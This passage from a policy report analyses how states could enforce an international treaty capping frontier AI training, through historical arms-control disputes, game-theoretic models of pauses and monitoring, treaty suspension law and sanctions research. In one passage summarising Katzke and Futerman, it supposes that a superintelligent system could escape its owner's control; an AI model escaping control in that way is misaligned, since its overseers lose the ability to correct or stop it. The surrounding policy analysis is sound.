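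The Krasnoyarsk radar was hard to explain away. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and one of its two buildings was 270 feet tall. Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge it until it began to operate. Even critics of the Reagan administration found this unconvincing. Yet the administration's first report called the radar only "almost certainly" a violation, and the administration took another year to drop the qualification. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site to save money. *Krasnoyarsk* (Michael Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2019) cites two former Soviet arms-control experts who recalled that a legal site in the far north would have meant brutal weather and no infrastructure.

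The United States stayed in the treaty and insisted that the radar come down. In return, Moscow proposed that the Americans stop work on their own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported, that they promise to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. In 1988 the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Carrying out this threat meant that Washington would also have to do without those agreements. The threat also came late, because the two sides had signed the INF Treaty the year before with the radar still in place. But Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons badly enough to give way, and in September 1989 he promised to dismantle the radar without conditions.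 His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in October. Dismantling began only the following May, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported.

The response worked, but it took more than six years. It helped that the United States could withhold its signature without anyone's permission. Koch and colleagues note that America's allies doubted the seriousness of the violation, and think it extremely doubtful that those allies would have held out for so long if they had been parties to the treaty. They also suspect that a Soviet government without Gorbachev might have resisted for longer. Radars of this kind took five to seven years to build, so the two sides could argue for years while this one was still under construction.

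The missile was much easier to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives US intelligence's account of how Russia disguised its tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal if the missile was for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as permitted, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

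Russia denied that any such missile existed until the United States published its designation in late 2017, then said that the missile existed but could not fly that far. American officials raised the matter more than thirty times, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019), and meanwhile Russia began to deploy the missile in December 2016. NATO's members did not declare that Russia appeared to be in violation until July 2018, four years after the public accusation, according to a NATO (2019) factsheet.

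The Obama administration was reluctant to retaliate because it thought the treaty still protected the United States and its allies. An article in The National Interest (2014) agreed, and proposed better tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe to reduce what Russia could gain. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against the entities that made the Russian missile and research on an American missile of the same class, and promised to end both if Russia complied. Russia did not comply, and the United States withdrew.

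In Iklé's terms, withdrawal was at most restorative. It freed the United States to build the same weapons, but NATO's defence ministers had already said that they did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Withdrawal also ended the treaty, and Russia kept its missile. Krepon suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the Russian General Staff had wanted such missiles back ever since Gorbachev gave them up. If he is right, the punishment gave Russia what it wanted.

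### MIRI's timetable

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for an inspection. Once the Council agrees, inspectors must get access to the site within 24 hours. Taken one after another, these deadlines add up to seven and a half days, plus however long the Council deliberates.

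The forbidden job from the first section, at $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would take about two weeks on 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. Even if the accuser noticed on the first day and the Council agreed at once, inspectors would arrive about halfway through. Better training methods will shorten the run needed to reach the same capability.

A deadline can force a government to answer, but not to answer truthfully. Within months, the Soviet Union had a cover story that its Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking, and Russia issued its denials immediately. Five days' notice also gives a guilty state time to hide a breach. Nobody could hide the radar, but the operators of a data centre could stop a training run, move the model elsewhere and run permitted work on the chips before the inspectors came.

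The greater weakness is that an inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council. If the accused state is part of that consensus, the United States or China can block an inspection of its own territory. The rule would then protect the two states with the most advanced AI and leave other states open to inspection.

Blocking an inspection is evidence of guilt, but weak evidence, because an innocent state may have military secrets at the site. If a guilty state would block an inspection nine times in ten and an innocent one three times in ten, blocking has an $L$ of 3 and raises the probability of guilt from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. Drafters could instead exclude the accused state from the decision to inspect, or let an inspection go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. The problem is smaller at declared sites, where Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical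 access to the chips from the start.

The draft also relies on American and Chinese intelligence services, which can operate without anyone's consent. Their findings might persuade few governments besides their own. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts recounts that American allegations of chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia failed to convince many allies in the 1980s, and that later claims about Iran and a factory in Sudan met similar doubts. Roberts infers that other governments find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in a punishment.

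### Small breaches and disowned ones

A government caught over the cap could blame a company. Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied how Sweden and Israel responded to accusations of torture, found that an accused state first denies the charge or calls the violation accidental. It then plays down the violation or recommits itself to the rules. In an AI case, it might say that a firm had trained the model without permission, fine the firm and promise closer supervision. That may be true, but if the treaty allows it as an excuse, governments have a reason not to look closely at their own firms. One solution is to require the state to delete the model and give up the chips regardless of who ordered the run, and to consider intent only when deciding on a further penalty.

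Some breaches would resemble the Russian missile tests. For example, a developer could train a model with $0.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and later train it further with the same amount. The draft's cap applies to total training computation, so the resulting model would be illegal, but inspectors would have to show that the second training run started from the first model.

Critics of plans that depend on monitoring argue that counting chips cannot make officials interpret ambiguous evidence candidly. Officials must still decide whether a gap in the records is a bookkeeping error or part of a secret project. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, led to such a dispute because American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. Wallop alleged that some of them lobbied for a more lenient formula in 1977 because the old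 one kept making the Soviet Union look guilty. Two geophysicists had already argued in *Scientific American* that charges of cheating rested on a miscalibrated curve. Estimating the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use would require a similar conversion, which could also be disputed, and officials who opposed an AI treaty could misread the result as easily as those who supported it.

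Graduated responses make it easier to act under doubt. Extra inspections do little harm to an innocent state, so $h$ is small. If $h$ is a quarter of $g$, a suspicion above 20 per cent justifies them, and a punisher can begin before it has proof. But a state may learn that a small excess brings nothing worse than more visits from inspectors. It can then accept those visits in exchange for a slightly larger model, and do the same the next year.

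Keeping a running record would make this harder. Suppose the initial probability of cheating is 5 per cent, and each anomaly is three times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is not. One anomaly raises the probability to 14 per cent, and officials who judge each incident separately will dismiss it every time. Three anomalies raise it to 59 per cent, provided they are independent and do not all come from the same faulty meter. Penalties could also depend on a state's total excess over several years, so that ten small breaches bring the same penalty as one large one.

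Koch and colleagues recommend that governments work out the likely violations and their own responses before they sign, and draw only red lines they are prepared to enforce. They concede that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat. An automatic penalty would leave officials less room to explain a breach away, but a false alarm could trigger it.

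## Resuming AI development as the punishment

The simplest response to a breach is to stop complying too. A state can resume training large models without allies, and it gets a better model by doing so. The United States did roughly this when it left the INF Treaty over a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty. With AI, though, the threat may be less credible, because the states that would have to carry it out feared a race enough to sign an agreement against it.

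### The right to suspend a treaty

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets an injured state stop complying with a treaty after a "material" breach. It defines this as unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose (FCDO 1980). A training run five times over the cap would surely qualify, but a run slightly over it might not.

If the treaty has only two members, the injured one may suspend or terminate it. In a larger treaty, all the members except the defector can do so by unanimous agreement. A member specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the defector. Any other member can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A breach of AI limits probably fits this description, since one member's secret lead could threaten all the others. LegaCarta's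 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that the Convention codifies customary law, so it matters less that the United States has never ratified it.

The procedure for suspending a treaty is slow. A state must notify the other members and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". If anyone objects, the parties have a year to settle the dispute before either can call for conciliation, and the conciliators' findings are not binding. The forbidden run from the first section would take two weeks, so an injured state would claim urgency or, as the Convention also allows, stop complying first and send its notice when the defector complained.

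A bigger problem is that suspension releases both states from their obligations to each other, so the defector may lawfully carry on. Penance requires the defector to comply while the punisher resumes development. Negotiators who want penance must write it into the treaty, which Article 60 allows. They would also need to deal with Article 72, which requires states to avoid acts during a suspension that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. A state can readmit inspectors when the suspension ends, but if it trained a model in the meantime, it can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy.

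The United States and Russia disagreed in 2023 over the law on suspending treaties. That February, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* points out that the treaty has no provision for suspension, but Russia accused the United States of a material breach. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid" and the American response lawful.

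That response was mild. The United States stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data in March. From June it also withheld routine notifications about its weapons and data from missile tests, and it refused inspections on its territory, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. It kept observing the limits on the weapons themselves, and Russia had said it would do the same. According to Lawfare, the State Department said it aimed to get Russia to comply again. Russia refused, and the treaty has since expired.

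The United States matched what Russia had done but did not build more weapons. If a defecting state has trained a model above the cap, responding in kind means training one too, and refusing that state's inspectors would be a weak substitute.

### A model in which the threat works

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a threat to resume development can sustain an agreement. Gan imagines two countries that have agreed to pause AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. One leads the other by six months. Either could secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it can resume its own development or keep waiting.

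A country's payoff depends on the risk of a catastrophe, what the country has if none occurs, and what it spends. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the world that follows is worth another 4. The two countries share that control equally if both pause or both race. If only one advances, it gets full control.

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Value if none occurs | Cost | Payoff |
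|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It advances, the other waits** | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Both pause** | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **It waits, the other advances** | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one country catches the other advancing its AI. If it resumes its own development, it regains a half share of control, which is worth 2 if catastrophe is avoided. The chance of that is 60 per cent, so the expected gain is 1.2. It also spends 0.6 more on development and raises its risk of not surviving by 20 percentage points. Survival is worth 1, so the total expected loss is 0.8. The gain exceeds the loss, so the country resumes development, and its threat to do so is credible.

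The country has to notice the breach before it can react. Gan measures monitoring by $m$, the rate per month at which it would reveal a secret advance. The response window, $w$, is the time in months between the start of a breach and the point at which no answer can undo its advantage. Monitoring reveals the breach within the window with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. A secret advance brings 3.2 if it stays hidden that long and 1.0 if it does not, so it fails to pay when

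$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \leq 2.5, \quad \text{which means} \quad mw \geq 0.383.$$

This corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of detecting the breach in time. The formula from the first section gives the same answer, with a gain of 0.7 from a successful breach and a loss of 1.5 from a failed one.

Monitoring is expensive, however. Gan assumes that it costs each country $27m$. Since cooperation is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, neither will pay more than 1.5 for it, and $m$ can't be higher than 0.0556. The two conditions can both hold only if

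$$w \geq \frac{0.383}{0.0556} = 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

With a shorter window, the countries could still deter a breach, but they would have to spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to them.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, twice its original lag. At first it makes 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has less to pick up as it gets closer. If both kinds of progress were steady, with $u$ the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research, the relation would be

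$$\frac{\text{catch-up time}}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

The ratio is about 2 for a follower that copies four fifths of its progress ($u = 4$) and 1 for a follower that does all of its own research.

The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. If the leader can restart immediately, its response window is the whole of the follower's catch-up time:

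| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed ($m$) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, each country would get less from the agreement than the payoff of 1.0 it expects from a race, so cooperation can't be sustained. A fixed detection standard can also become useless without anyone noticing. An inspectorate that promises to find any breach within a year would be adequate at the start of the pause, but by month 12 a violator needs less than nine months to catch up.

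Almost all of these numbers are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The risks, development costs and monitoring cost are also illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Cooperation lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but can't begin if it costs twice as much. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost. Gan also fixes the window for a breach by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

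The date of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast. The direction of the change is more reliable, because it requires only that compute keeps growing and that a secret programme can use it. An agreement that also capped the stock of chips would slow the change.

Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the same example, a leader that stayed paused for all 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster. If only that final milestone matters, the follower has little to gain from its breach and needs little deterrence.

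The level of monitoring that deters a breach still leaves a 68 per cent chance that a breach would succeed. A government might accept this if it trusted the other side to calculate as Gan does, but most would want better odds. By Gan's figures, even if both countries put everything they gain from the agreement into monitoring, their chance of catching a breach in time would be only 49 per cent at the start of the pause.

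### Too afraid to restart

The threat depends on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. Let $p_2$ be the probability of catastrophe when both race, which Gan sets at 0.4. With the other inputs unchanged, a country that has caught its rival restarts only if

$$2(1 - p_2) > 0.6 + (p_2 - 0.2), \quad \text{which means} \quad p_2 < 0.53.$$

This threshold was calculated for this report from Gan's inputs and is not one of Gan's results. At a probability of 0.6, the injured country would gain 0.8 and lose 1.0 by restarting, so it would rather wait and let the other country win. Better monitoring doesn't help, because the injured country wouldn't act on what it learned.

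Below the threshold, more fear of a race strengthens the agreement, because a more dangerous race is a heavier penalty and avoiding it is worth more money. As $p_2$ rises from 0.4 to just under 0.53, the shortest workable response window falls from 6.89 months to about 4.5, and cooperation lasts until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. If $p_2$ rises slightly further, the threat to resume development is no longer credible and the agreement can't begin.

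Gan finds a similar effect using the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would not resume development, so its threat to do so is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. Something else would have to deter a breach in the first six months.

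To win support for a treaty limiting AI, a leader may tell voters that a race would probably end in disaster. A rival that believes the leader means it will also conclude that the leader won't race. Leaders who share the fears behind MIRI's draft would be in this position, so they would need some way to stop the defector's project instead of copying it.

A threat of partial restart might be more credible than a threat of a full race. The injured state could raise its own cap to the level the defector reached, and go no further unless the defector did. Gan's model allows only a full race or continued waiting. A limited response would add less risk, but it would also punish the defector less, and the defector might be content with a higher cap for everyone.

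### The bargain that the model excludes

Suppose that $p_2$ is 0.4 and one country has just caught the other breaking the pause. Gan compares the injured country's payoff from restarting, 1.0, with its payoff from waiting, 0.6. But both countries would prefer to return to the pause and get 2.5 each. Gan excludes this bargain by assuming that a country can't stop its programme once it has started advancing, and lists renegotiation among the problems the model doesn't solve.

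Real governments can stop a training run in an afternoon. If the defector offers to stop, the injured country gets 2.5 by accepting and 1.0 by restarting its own development. The threat to restart is therefore credible in Gan's model but not renegotiation-proof. This conclusion is also this report's own, drawn from Gan's payoffs. A defector that expects forgiveness gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 2.5 if somebody does, so it may as well defect.

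The threat could still be credible if the injured country distrusts the defector. Suppose the injured country forgives the first breach, and the defector then cheats again and succeeds with probability $x$. Forgiveness is worth $2.5 - 1.9x$, which is less than 1.0 only if $x$ is above 0.79, or about four in five. The injured country might expect a second, successful breach with that probability from a government that refused any extra inspections. It would find it much harder to refuse forgiveness to a defector that shut down its data centre and invited inspectors in.

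The same gap appears in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of agreements that rely on security devices built into AI chips. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth $W$, a race ends in catastrophe with probability $P$, and the first to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability $v$, then nobody defects as long as

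$$W(1-P)\,v < 1.$$

With $W = 1.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the agreement holds unless the first defector has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie assume that a state always abandons the agreement once it detects a breach. But whenever the condition holds, a race is worth less than 1 to the defector and even less to a state that starts second and is less likely to win, so both would rather restore the agreement. Aarne and Petrie do consider recovery after a small violation, and suggest that the defector could accept more intrusive inspections for a time.

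### Whether fear makes enforcement unnecessary

A state that is frightened of AI might not cheat in the first place. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue along these lines against an American race to superintelligence. They start from the premises of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

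Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to comply if the other does and to race only if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both comply and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will comply with probability $x$ should comply too if

$$10x \geq 2x + (1-x), \quad \text{which means} \quad x \geq \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

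Even an 11 per cent chance that the other side is honest is enough to make complying worthwhile, so verification can be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would probably need little enforcement. Forgiving a violation would do no harm either, because neither side wants to cheat if the other complies.

Gan's payoffs give a way to test this. Let $p_1$ be the risk of catastrophe when only one country advances, which Gan sets at 0.2. A lone advance stops being worthwhile when

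$$5(1-p_1) - 0.8 < 2.5, \quad \text{which means} \quad p_1 > 0.34.$$

Enforcement becomes unnecessary if each government believes that its own project has more than about a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe, even with no rival racing against it. Some governments may come to believe this, but many people who fear a race think the danger comes from haste and that their own side would be careful with a comfortable lead.

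A government might put the risk at 30 per cent if it advances alone and 60 per cent if both countries race. It gets 2.7 from an unanswered breach and 2.5 from complying, so it is tempted to cheat. If the other government has the same beliefs and discovers the breach, that government gets 0.4 by restarting and 0.5 by waiting, so it waits. Both governments are very frightened of a race, but each has a reason to cheat and no reason to fear that the other will restart, so an agreement between them needs some other kind of enforcement.

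The three dangers also differ in how well they would restrain a government. Loss of control would threaten a defector whatever other states did. War is a danger only if rivals would attack, so relying on it means relying on force to enforce the treaty. Katzke and Futerman come close to saying this when they suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". Concentration of power is a danger to the country's citizens, but the officials who decide whether to break the treaty might be the ones who would hold that power.

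Katzke and Futerman also describe an America that builds superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will otherwise build it. By the same reasoning, America would hold back if it put China's chance below 10 per cent. Inspections could lower that estimate, as could a punishment that China was known to fear. Their argument best supports the idea that a moderate penalty might be enough between governments that already share these beliefs.

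### How long a restart takes

A state willing to restart may still be unable to do so quickly. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between detection and restart moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. The same catch-up times imply that cooperation would end at about month 7 if the state observed the Vienna Convention's three-month notice period. If the delay were longer than about five months, the agreement could not begin.

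Some methods of enforcing AI limits would lengthen this delay. Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using their proposed security devices. In a verification agreement, the chips only report their activity, and a state that learns of a breach can immediately use its own chips for forbidden work. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden training. If one state secretly finds a way around the rules, the compliant states may need time to lift the limits on their own chips, while the defector builds its lead.

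The defector might be able to prolong the delay. The chips would accept new rules only if all the member states, or a large fraction of them, signed the rules cryptographically. A defector whose signature was necessary could refuse to sign, which would keep the others' chips restricted and leave it the only state free of the rules. For the threat of a restart to stay credible, the treaty would have to let the remaining members unlock their chips without the defector's consent. With only two members, each could then unlock its own chips whenever it liked, so the rules would no longer bind either of them.

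For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable. Its drawback is that if it broke down, both states would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could begin a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie would favour built-in rules if a few hours of forbidden computation could bring a decisive advantage, because restarting development would then be too slow a response, but they don't find this particularly plausible at present.

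A state can also shorten the delay by keeping its research teams together, reserving a data centre and planning the first training run in advance. But a state intending to cheat would make the same preparations, so inspectors would struggle to tell a deterrent from the first stage of a breach.

### Leaving lawfully

If the treaty allows withdrawal, a state that wants to exceed the cap can leave rather than violate it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes an agreement with an initial term of five years that lets a member withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Arms-control treaties commonly have such clauses, and the United States used one to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002.

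Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for those chips. The members need time to stay ahead of it. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke sets the notice at that length. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave the clause out.

The threat to resume development works better against an open departure than against a secret breach, because the other members have four months' warning. They can give notice on the same day as the departing state and be free to train at the same time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, went further. If any member gave notice, the treaty would end for all of them two years later.

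But an exit clause also makes leaving more respectable, which weakens another deterrent, the fear of a damaged reputation. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down one another's AI projects, and expects great powers in that case to face only minor material consequences for a violation. Their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputation. A government that gives its four months' notice and cites an extraordinary event may avoid much of the damage, even if it has invented the event, though other states may not accept the excuse. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognize the withdrawal.

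Reputation matters to the punisher as well. A state that resumes training in response to a breach looks like the injured party only if other governments accept that the breach happened. Otherwise it looks like the state that destroyed the agreement, and the defector will encourage that view, as Russia did when it accused the United States of breaking New START first. How much either state would care about its reputation depends on what it still needs from other countries. Finke argues that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with countries that lack it, but is unsure that they will.

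## Trade and financial sanctions and their cost to the states that impose them

A government that won't resume its own AI training because it fears a race can still stop trading with a state that breaks the limits and freeze that state's bank accounts. A large economy can do this without new technology or anyone's consent, but its own exporters, banks and consumers bear part of the cost.

### The punisher's cost test

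Suppose the defector's forbidden project is still under way. Let $q$ be the probability that it succeeds if nobody responds (earlier, $q$ was the chance of catching a breach), and let $L$ be the punisher's loss if it does. Sanctions would lower that probability by $\Delta q$ and cost the punisher $s$. They are worth imposing if

$$s < L\,\Delta q.$$

The embargo in the two-state game failed this test because the breach was already over. The embargo could not prevent it, so $\Delta q$ was zero and any cost to the state imposing the embargo outweighed the benefit.

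Suppose, for illustration, that the project has a 60 per cent chance of success, that success would cost the punisher 1,000 billion dollars in lost security and trade, and that sanctions have a 25 per cent chance of persuading the defector to stop. Sanctions then lower the chance of success to 45 per cent, so $\Delta q$ is 0.15 and they are worth 150 billion dollars to the punisher. If they cost 100 billion, the punisher should impose them.

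Now suppose the defector retaliates by closing its market to the punisher's exports and withholding goods the punisher needs. This costs the punisher another 80 billion.

| Billions of dollars | No retaliation | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of sanctions ($s$)** | 100 | 180 |
| **Expected gain ($L\,\Delta q$)** | 150 | 150 |
| **Net result for the punisher** | +50 | −30 |
| **Chance of stopping the project that would justify the cost** | 17% | 30% |

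The defector may be able to deter sanctions just by threatening to retaliate. In this example, the punisher holds back if it thinks retaliation is more than 62.5 per cent likely. But retaliation hurts the defector too, so its threat also has to be credible.

The result depends heavily on $L$, which nobody can measure. If the punisher thinks it would lose 10 trillion dollars if the project succeeded, sanctions that cost it 180 billion dollars are worth imposing even if they lower the project's chance of success by only two percentage points. Greater fear of the project therefore makes the threat of sanctions more credible, whereas too much fear made the threat to resume development less credible. A government that sees the project as ordinary commercial rivalry will put $L$ much lower and let the project continue.

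Once a state has an AI model that breaks the limits, sanctions can no longer stop it from getting one. The state imposing the sanctions then needs another reason to keep paying for them, and its exporters will want their customers back.

### How often sanctions work

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how often economic sanctions change a government's behaviour. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known early dataset, and in their 1990 edition they counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or just over a third. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 and accepted only five, which reduced the success rate to about 4 per cent. Of the other 35, Pape attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, did not class six as economic sanctions,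 and considered three impossible to judge.

The two counts measure partly different things. Hufbauer and colleagues credited sanctions for contributing to a result, while Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve it alone. Under a treaty that also permits air strikes, as MIRI's draft does, sanctions might succeed more often than Pape's figure suggests, because the defector would also fear the strikes.

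Pape also excluded disputes purely about trade. A demand to abandon an AI project is closer to the political demands he kept. Pape argues that in political disputes, nationalism makes people willing to endure considerable hardship, and governments can find substitutes for lost imports or shift the burden onto groups whose support they don't need.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, took a broader approach. Their dataset has 1,412 cases, of which almost half are trade disputes and 567 never went beyond a threat. In 388 cases the dispute was still going on or the outcome was unknown. The success rate depends on how one treats those cases and on what counts as success:

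| What counts as success | All cases | Cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The target gives in, wholly or partly** | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| **The target gives in or the two sides settle** | 40.8% | 56% |
| **The punisher gets more of what it wanted than the target does** | 32.2% | 44% |

According to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), the academic consensus is that conventional trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change about 40 per cent of the time. Most targeted sanctions, such as bans on selling luxury goods, do so about 20 per cent of the time.

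Threats alone have succeeded at a higher rate than imposed sanctions. If settlements count as successes, Morgan and colleagues' data include 576 successes, 262 of them before governments imposed any sanctions. By this measure, governments succeeded about 46 per cent of the time when they only threatened sanctions and 37 per cent when they imposed them.

Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a state that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. The states that end up under sanctions are therefore mostly those that have decided to endure them. This explains why imposed sanctions have poor results, and it means those results are weak evidence of how many other states gave way to a threat. Drezner found strong support for this in data on disputes with economic or regulatory goals.

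An agreement with a believable threat of sanctions might therefore prevent breaches that no dataset would record. But a state that breaks the limits anyway has already concluded that it can bear the sanctions or that they will never be imposed. Sanctions usually fail against such states, so the other members should expect a smaller $\Delta q$ than the average success rate suggests.

### Why rivals concede little

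The United States and China would be particularly difficult targets for each other. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that a government under pressure thinks about future disputes as well as the present one. If it gives in to a rival, it loses the point at issue, strengthens the rival for the next dispute and acquires a reputation for yielding. It worries much less about this with an ally. The punisher makes the same calculation in reverse, so it imposes sanctions on rivals readily, even at considerable cost to itself, but gets less from them. Drezner's predictions are as follows:

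| | The two states expect few conflicts | The two states expect many conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions hurt the target far more than the punisher** | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| **Sanctions hurt the target only slightly more** | The punisher doesn't try | Minor concessions |

Drezner illustrates the pattern with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet it surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. The United States withheld 10 billion dollars in loan guarantees from Israel, a friendly state, to stop it from building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused, but it lost the 1992 election and its successor agreed to a freeze. Drezner found in a later article, *How not to sanction*, that the sanctions the United States reimposed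 on Iran in 2018 had also caused crippling costs but no observable concessions.

For AI limits, this suggests that Washington and Beijing might be quite willing to sanction each other, because each would gain from weakening the other. That gain could also keep the sanctions in place when both sides would otherwise prefer to forgive. But a defector has a reason to stop its project only if it expects the sanctions to end once it stops, and a rival that gains from them may find another reason to continue them. The defector may then decide that it might as well finish the model.

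A demand to give up advanced AI would also heighten the fear that Drezner describes, because the defector would be surrendering the capability it expects to need in the next dispute.

### Antigua's unused rights

A small state may have the legal right to impose sanctions but be unable to afford them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) relies on its members to enforce its rulings. If a member loses a case and doesn't change its policy, the WTO can authorize the complainant to suspend trade obligations towards that member, up to the value of the complainant's losses. Antigua and Barbuda brought a case in 2003 against American restrictions on foreign online gambling, and won.

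In 2007, WTO arbitrators set Antigua's loss at $21 million a year, far less than Antigua had asked for but much more than the $500,000 the United States had calculated. Antigua was buying roughly $102 million of American services a year, so in principle it had enough trade to restrict. But it argued that restricting this trade would hurt its own citizens and have almost no effect on the United States. For example, it had considered restricting telecommunications services, but found that it imported only about $5 million of them and that its consumers would face disruption and higher prices.

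The arbitrators took this argument seriously and cited an earlier ruling on Ecuador's dispute with the European Communities over bananas, which recognized that a state heavily dependent on imports may suffer more from its own retaliation than its target does.

Antigua received a less painful remedy, the right to stop protecting American intellectual property worth up to 21 million dollars a year. It could, for instance, have let local firms sell American films without paying for them. Copying makes money, so $s$ would have been negative under the cost test, and this looks like a punishment that survives renegotiation.

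Yet when Antigua complained strongly at the WTO in June 2014, it made no direct threat to use its remedy, according to IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that Antigua had still received no payment by January 2025. Lionel Hurst, the prime minister's chief of staff, thought a settlement might take almost another generation. He also called the United States "still our most important trading partner" and said Antigua would go on cultivating the relationship.

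Antigua could have lost much more than the copied films were worth. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, published by the US International Trade Commission, notes that tourism generated more than half of the country's GDP and that a third of its tourists came from the United States. Copying might have been profitable, but if Antigua had lost even a modest share of those visitors as a result, $s$ would have been positive again.

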